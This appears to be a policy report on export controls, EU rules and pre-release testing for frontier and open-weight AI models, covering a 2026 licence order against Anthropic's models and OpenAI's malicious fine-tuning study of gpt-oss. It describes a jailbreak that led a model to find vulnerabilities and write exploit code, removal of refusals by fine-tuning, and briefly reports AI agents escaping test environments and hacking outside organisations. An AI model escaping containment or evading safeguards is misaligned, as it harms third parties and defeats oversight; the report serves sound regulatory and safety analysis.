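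The rule did not control open weights, however much computing power went into them. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, even if its training passed the threshold. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the cut-off was the minimum number of operations needed to match the most advanced open-weight model. If that number were 4 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence. If a developer then published a better open model, the cut-off would rise without any decision by BIS.

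This clause made marginal risk a legal test, because BIS controlled a closed model's weights only if they offered more than people could already download. But it used training operations as a proxy for capability, so BIS would not have controlled a model trained with modest compute, even if it was unusually good at designing pathogens.

A closed model built on an open one could also need a licence. According to Perkins Coie, this depended on whether the new developer's further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the model's total, whichever was higher. A company that took an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and privately added 4 × 10^25 would stay under the limit. If it added 10^26, a third of the new total, it would need a licence to export the result unless it published the weights.

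The rule mainly addressed who would receive the weights and how well they would protect them. It did not require a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required operators to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. Extra protections applied if someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

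The same conditions allowed data centres abroad to offer models through an API unless the government placed equivalent limits on computing in the United States. They also exempted the intentional publication of weights. BIS had therefore controlled the movement of secret weights, but not hosted use or open release.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption for open weights left most open-source development outside the controls. That is correct, but the exemption made sense for weights that were already public. It is harder to defend for a new model that is better than any open one. The developer might have needed a licence to send that model's weights to one company in China, but not to publish them for everyone, including that company.

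The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. This objection did not concern the rule's treatment of open weights. Without the rule, the export regulations had no category specifically for model weights.

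### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had much stronger safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. The launch came a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models.

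Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to get round some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused.

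On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

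Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new launches. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

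### The evidence on each side

The models had already undergone more testing than any of the three state laws requires. Anthropic said that it, the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that some narrower jailbreaks would probably work.

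The government considered the Amazon jailbreak serious. Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic disagreed on grounds of marginal risk. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. It also reported that every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

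If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. The results came from the company that wanted its product back, but they were specific enough for others to check, whereas the government did not publish its evidence. The tests could not show that a variation on the technique would be equally harmless, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

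The letter also gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had no stated standard to meet. NTIA had wanted evidence before any restriction, but here the restriction came first, and the two sides then spent more than two weeks working out what would be enough to lift it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the real failure was the lack of any trusted process for judging the claim, a criticism that holds whether or not the jailbreak was dangerous.

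### Is access to a hosted model an export?

When someone in Paris uses Fable, their prompt goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the weights don't move. Lawyers disagreed about whether anything had been exported, and Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Weights fit the regulations best because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A control on weights could therefore apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with them, but it would not apply to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

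A model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. But Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the two models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. This theory would more easily support a ban on certain answers than a ban on routine requests, such as asking Fable to edit a letter.

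The order as Anthropic received it depended on the third theory, that access itself is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. BIS also wrote in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as releasing it. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

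Foreign labs can ask a hosted model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a process called distillation. Commerce could argue that a hosted model therefore reveals more than ordinary cloud software, but the possibility of distillation is weak grounds for treating a chat with Fable as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

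The letter's scope was also a problem. One of the two provisions it cited deals with military-intelligence users from listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about such users, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner. The other provision is broader, allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but it does not settle whether access is an export.

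Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. This looks like a weak defence, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable widely but had not given the public the software. An open-weight developer would have a much better claim to the exclusion, since anyone could obtain and copy its model.

Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review found it novel and uncertain. Harvard Law Review's view is stronger on access, because BIS's earlier opinions support it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. No court decided the question, and the department could try the same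 theory again.

### The end of the order

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable, the model with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. The decision was consistent with structured access, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were, although ranking the models by capability would suggest the opposite.

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The first and last letters were 18 days apart, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable on 1 July.

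By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would share information about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These were one company's commitments rather than industry rules, but they meant that after the dispute a hosted developer had more evidence to supply before its next launch, while open-weight developers had no new duties.

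Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may have weakened the government's case, but the order quickly forced a host to negotiate, and the administration obtained a new safeguard and several promises before it gave way.

### If the weights had been public

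If Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on 9 June, the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter three days later, and Anthropic could have closed its API and download page. But people abroad would have kept the copies they had downloaded, and Anthropic could not have installed the new classifier on those copies. The published-information exclusion would probably also have put the weights outside the regulations.

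The hosted model was available for three days before the shutdown. In the calculation at the start of this report, that makes T, the months of exposure, about 0.1, compared with 24 for the illustrative open release.

The day after the order, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence with few restrictions. Lawfare reports that the company advertised access without borders for any business that ran the model on its own hardware. Z.AI must have trained the model long before the order, so the order did not cause the release. But it gave the company a good sales argument, because customers with a downloaded copy did not have to worry that the US government would suddenly cut off their access.

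Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are steps that people cannot easily avoid. The diffusion rule shows where some of these might be.

Export controls on chips can slow a lab before it has any weights to publish, and they can limit how many people a foreign company serves with a downloaded model. They do much less against a small group that needs only one copy of the model. The diffusion rule also warned cloud providers to ask certain foreign customers whether they planned to export the powerful models they were training.

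A government could also control private improvements to open models, as the diffusion rule did when further training exceeded a set limit. Such a control would affect a company that added dangerous abilities to an open model and sold the new weights to selected customers abroad, but it would fail if the company published those weights.

Regulators' remaining opportunity is before publication, while the developer still has the only copies of the weights. A licence requirement then could make the developer show what its model can do after malicious fine-tuning. It would also raise constitutional questions that chip controls avoid. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

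### China's draft list of October 2026

China has moved closer to requiring a licence to publish weights. In July 2026, as US officials prepared restrictions on Chinese AI companies, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export limits that would include open weights. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, according to "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026).

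The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not recall the many Chinese models that people have downloaded. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. This appears to mean that a lab could need permission to publish a new model that used a listed technology, although the permission would be easier to get than an ordinary export licence.

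The draft treats hosted access in the opposite way to the American order. It covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. Apparently, a Chinese lab could let customers in Brazil use its newest model online without a licence, but would need one to publish the weights.

| Activity | US diffusion rule, January 2025 | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft list, October 2026 |
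|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence above the threshold, with exceptions | Licence for the two named models | Controlled for restricted models |
| Letting foreigners use a hosted model | No licence | Licence for the two named models | Not covered |
| Publishing new weights | No licence | Not at issue, because Anthropic kept the weights | Simplified licensing for listed technologies |
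| Sharing weights that are already public | No licence | Not at issue | Exempt |

The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A licence application would let officials ask for safety tests before an open release, which China's rules for public chatbots do not. Officials could equally use it to protect commercial secrets or keep an advantage over foreign rivals, and a model could pass that kind of review without any test for dangerous abilities.

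The list was still a draft, but "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect.

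## 2025 and 2026: what the EU's code of practice asks of open-weight models

The EU allows developers to publish weights without a licence, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. The article gives little detail on how to do this. The European Commission supplied more on 10 July 2025 in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

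The code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others must show this in some other way. The safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments that apply to both hosted and open-weight models. Only three refer to downloadable weights, but the form of release affects what a developer has to show under several others.

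### The release plan in the risk assessment

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. The assessment must always cover large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before placing the model on the market. The chapter contains a release ban similar to the one in SB 1047, except that each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

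Developers must consider the form of release at the first step, when they work through a list of possible sources of risk. The list includes "release and distribution strategies", how easily an attacker could remove the model's guardrails, and how many people might want to misuse it. Some items count against hosted models instead, such as the chance that someone steals the weights.

Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, later gains in its abilities, and safeguards that people bypass or disable. A host can tighten its filters when a new attack appears, but an open-weight developer's margin has to cover whatever others may do with their copies for as long as those copies remain useful. The chapter sets no minimum size for the margin.

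### Tests without safeguards

Evaluators must draw out a model's full abilities with methods at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse it. Those people can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its evaluators must do so too. The chapter names fine-tuning as one of the methods for any model, and it counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model under assessment. These provisions weaken the argument that a host offering no fine-tuning can skip it in evaluations because its attackers have only prompts. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse.

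Developers of both open-weight and hosted models should therefore learn what their model can do without its refusals. The form of release matters more when they decide how much to rely on their safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The more a developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it.

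Developers have to test the safeguards they rely on, which means attacking the filter for a hosted model and trying to remove the trained refusals for an open-weight one. If an open-weight developer succeeds in removing the refusals, it needs another reason to consider the release acceptable. It might show that the model adds little risk even without refusals, or that it kept dangerous material out of the training data and the missing knowledge is hard to restore.

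A provider could also delay releasing the weights. The chapter's examples of safeguards include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" and limiting an API to vetted users. Partnership on AI and NIST gave similar advice, but neither they nor the code sets a minimum waiting period.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, however it is released. A developer can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then treat its results as more uncertain. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

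### Models "similarly safe or safer" than another

A developer can skip the outside evaluation, and some other duties, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. It also must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, or have any known difference in safeguards that materially raises the risk.

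The developer must also have all the information about the reference model that it would need for a full assessment. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that companies typically have this information only about their own models. Someone else's open-weight model could serve as the reference, but its weights alone are not enough.

A company might want to use its hosted model as the reference for an open release of the same weights. The benchmark scores would be identical, but the chapter compares individual versions of a model, and these two have different safeguards. The open version has no filters, and attackers can fine-tune it. The open release should therefore not qualify for the exemption if the hosted version needed its filters to keep the risk acceptable.

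The rule for older models has a weak point. A model that reached the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The effect is limited because a new model can use that reference only if it is no more capable in any important way, and the best open models of late 2026 are well beyond those of mid-2025.

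### The security commitment

Commitment 6 is the only part of the code whose wording treats open weights more lightly. Signatories must protect a model from theft only until they publish its weights or securely delete them. Before publication, an open-weight developer has the same duties as a host, including encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. Without these protections, a thief could release the model before the developer had finished testing it.

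A second exception helps hosts by exempting a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, included the same exception in a sample safety framework based largely on the code. The reasoning is that stealing a model adds little marginal risk when the thief could download a better one for free. The US diffusion rule had a similar exemption, but it compared training operations rather than capabilities.

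Comparing capabilities is better in principle but harder to apply. A hosted model might be worse than the best open model at writing code but better at answering questions about viruses. The chapter does not explain how to compare the two, although signatories are expected to interpret every measure in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. On that reading, the hosted model should keep its protection if its ability to answer questions about viruses is what makes it dangerous.

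The exception covers only security. A developer cannot use the existence of a better open model to avoid assessing its own.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, developers must look for signs that the risks are no longer acceptable. A developer that runs products built on its own model must monitor the model in those products. The chapter lists other methods to consider, including bug bounties, user feedback and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. An open-weight developer with no hosted service would depend on these other methods.

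Under the chapter, this monitoring lasts until the developer retires the model from the market. An open-weight developer could argue that its duty ends when it closes the download page, even though people still use and share the copies they downloaded.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer), and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may provide access by publishing the weights, which makes the duty easier for open-weight developers to meet. However, a developer with a separate, unpublished helpful-only version would still have to share it with evaluators.

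The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois also count from the developer's knowledge, but the chapter also requires signatories to check police reports, news, social media and incident databases. These searches could considerably increase the number of incidents an open-weight developer finds. Signatories must also tell users, and companies that modify the model, how to report problems.

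### One model, hosted in January and published in July

Suppose the Canadian company from the earlier EU example signs the code and changes its plans for its largest model, which it trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. It offers the model through an API in January 2027 and publishes the weights in July.

The figures in this example are illustrative. In January, testers use jailbreaks to ask a model for help with a dangerous pathogen. The jailbreaks get past the model's refusals in 10% of attempts, and a filter blocks 95% of the resulting answers, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. The company decides that this risk is acceptable. In July, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, and after cheap fine-tuning it answers 90% of the same requests. The success rate is now 180 times as high, so most of the January case no longer applies.

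| Evidence | Hosted version, January | Open version, July |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities without refusals | Tests of a version with few or no safeguards | The same results, if the tests included the fine-tuning an attacker could do |
| Ways the harm could happen | Misuse through the API, or theft of the weights | The same analysis, with modified copies added |
| Trained refusals | Resistance to jailbreaks | Resistance to fine-tuning as well |
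| Filters | Share of harmful answers blocked | No credit |
| Account checks and bans | Records of how well they work | No credit |
| Use after release | The company's own logs | Public sites, user reports and outside research |
| Protection from theft | For as long as the weights are private | Until publication |
| Case for release | Few attacks succeed with the safeguards in place | The model adds little risk without them, or has lasting protection such as missing knowledge |

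The logs from January to June could help the company predict what people will try to do with the downloaded model. They would be little help in estimating how often those attempts would succeed, because the filter was on throughout.

The company makes its case in a "model report", which it must give to the EU's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The AI Office would then have an estimate of the unprotected model's risk in January, six months before the open release. The report must also describe the versions the company is "going to" release and how their safeguards differ. If the company already planned to publish the weights, it should have said so in January. The Commission's guidelines don't require companies to include this plan in the two-week notice.

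In July, the company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release, and removing the filter would do that. If the cause is "a deliberate change to a model", it must finish the update and a full new assessment before release. The weights have not changed, but the chapter counts versions with different safeguards as different versions of a model. Measure 4.2 would also stop the company from offering the open version unless it had found the risks acceptable. The better reading is therefore that the company must reassess the model before it publishes the weights. The three US state laws would probably not require a new report for the same sequence.

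The AI Office might still see the evidence too late. A developer has five business days to send an updated report after approving it internally, so the weights could be public before the report arrives. For a new model, a developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for release. If such a developer published weights on Monday 1 March 2027, it could submit the full test results on 22 March, three weeks after people could first copy the weights.

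### Whether the bar is higher for open release

When a model is dangerous without its safeguards, the code is harder to meet for an open release than for a hosted one, because only a host can rely on filters and account checks to show that the risk is acceptable. When the risk would be acceptable even without safeguards, the code requires nearly the same tests for both kinds of release, and it requires less of the open-weight developer on security and evaluator access.

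How often the difference matters depends on how much risk the developer considers acceptable. Two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions about publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly, and they propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The code requires developers to define risk tiers and the safeguards for each one, but it does not specify the tier at which they should keep the weights private.

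### Signatories

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI have all published open weights, so signing is compatible with open release. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the August list either. These companies must still meet the Article 55 duties if they place a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The Commission warns in its guidelines that it may send non-signatories more requests for information, since it will know less about how they comply.

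A separate EU code covers the labelling of AI-generated content and does not require tests for dangerous abilities. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), about 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed it by August 2026, but the main Chinese model developers had not.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It has few people to do this. The Next Web put the enforcing unit's staff at 36, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had supported increasing the AI Office's safety unit to 100.

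The EU's digital omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, does not appear to have altered these duties. It postponed the rules for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the same basic duties as before, with additional ones for systemic-risk models.

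The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

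Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Developers that host their models have more to do to prevent theft and give evaluators access, while monitoring is harder for open-weight developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

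The Commission does not appear to have announced any action over an open-weight release or against a Chinese developer. It did not name the companies that received the August requests, so some of them may be Chinese or publish open weights. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that the safety requests went to developers from different regions. AI Office staff can download and test open models without asking the developer for access.

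The most advanced cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked four other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

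The legal dispute in these cases could affect open-weight developers too. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests of unreleased models. Huxiu's article argues that the duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market. If that is right, the Commission could fine a developer for skipping the assessment before an open release, but it might have no power to intervene until the weights were public.

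In an open letter that Uuk summarises, a coalition of civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argues that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The coalition wants the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Officials can repeat many of the tests on open-weight models, but under the code's timetable they may have to wait until after the release.

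## 2025 and 2026: what open-weight developers test before release

The EU's code of practice calls for fine-tuning tests, but it is voluntary, and the Chinese labs that publish most of the largest open-weight models were not among its first signatories. Developers usually decide for themselves whether to run such a test. OpenAI ran one in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

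### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Google and Meta had supported earlier open releases by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. Taking the attacker's role, they fine-tuned a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

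OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous abilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little once the weights were public.

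They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text.

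| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted model o3 | One point ahead on one of four internal tests and behind on three; about level on outside tests | Behind on hacking puzzles; neither model completed a simulated network attack without hints |
| Other open-weight models | Generally ahead after fine-tuning; before it, a rival scored at or near gpt-oss on most tests | No comparison |

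OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, so a model that scored lower than o3 was presumably below High too. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They concluded that the release might add a little biological risk.

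The study had several weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. The training sets were small, the software tools were basic, and the researchers did not try to teach the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. The cybersecurity results also depend on the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many tries could be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but they would be conspicuous on a live network.

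The results reflect the fine-tuning methods of mid-2025, but the weights will remain available as those methods improve. Wallace and colleagues note that small advances can add up, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### METR's review of the study

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, including five of the six it had marked as highly urgent. In one case, OpenAI corrected a test about finding errors in laboratory protocols, which had overestimated performance, and reran every model on it.

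That test, ProtocolQA, was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, according to METR. The claim that o3 was below High, and that gpt-oss was therefore below it too, may have relied heavily on this result.

METR's remaining urgent recommendation was for OpenAI to publish clear criteria for its High capability level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see gpt-oss's scores but do not know what score would have stopped the release.

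OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or companies that might accidentally make the model more dangerous. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

### Why a hosted launch needs less of this evidence

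Someone who can only send prompts to a model may get past its refusals but cannot retrain it. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 in the biology tests to estimate what such a person could get from the model. A developer that keeps its weights secure and offers no fine-tuning can learn most of what it needs from a test like this, so it has much less reason to spend heavily on making the model more dangerous.

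The High threshold also has different consequences for hosted and open-weight releases. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology but released it because it could put safeguards around the service. If gpt-oss had reached High, its release would have been much harder to justify.

The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. A host may notice the earlier attempts and close the account, but an open-weight developer can't see how many times someone has tried. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model.

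### The RAND review of 37 model families

OpenAI's study was unusual. Paskov and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND in May 2026, argue that evaluation practices designed mainly for closed models fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, one met all four of their criteria for "proportional evaluation", and most met none.

A review of this kind depends heavily on what developers disclose. It can show that regulators and users lack the evidence they would need to judge a release, but not that a lab ran no tests, because a lab may keep its results private for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. A missing test also does not mean that a model is dangerous, and a published test may still be poor.

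Counting families also gives each one equal weight, regardless of size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators in mid-2025 were about 400 times the size of others. Missing evidence about a tiny model matters less than missing evidence about one close to the frontier, so the finding would be more worrying if the gaps were concentrated among the most capable families.

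Cost may explain some of the gaps, but not all. Few small labs could afford to imitate an attacker with millions of dollars of computing power, but testing how easily a model's refusals can be removed is much cheaper. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes. A lab could run that test and then measure what the unprotected model can do, even if it could not afford to train the model to gain new abilities.

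Gaps in a developer's pre-release testing are harder for anyone else to fill later. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open models are in circulation, new ones appear continually, and fine-tuning attacks are expensive to run on all of them. One thorough test by the original developer could cover many of the modifications that outsiders would otherwise have to examine one by one.

### Tests by CAISI and AISI

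Governments have supplied some of the missing evidence. They don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers.

| Model | Tester and date of report | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | CAISI, September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption | Behind US models |
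| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, late 2025 | Capabilities | The most capable Chinese model when it came out |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Capabilities and cost | About 8 months behind leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Capabilities, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards | Cyber skill similar to Opus 4.6; did not refuse to write exploits |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier |
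| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |

The early reports were partly about commercial competition. When NIST announced the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". A comparison of price and popularity may help a buyer, but it provides little evidence about whether publishing the weights was safe.

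CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much better on its developer's chosen tests than on others. By DeepSeek's figures, it performed roughly as well as models that were about two months old, while CAISI's results showed it performing as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some of them were not public.

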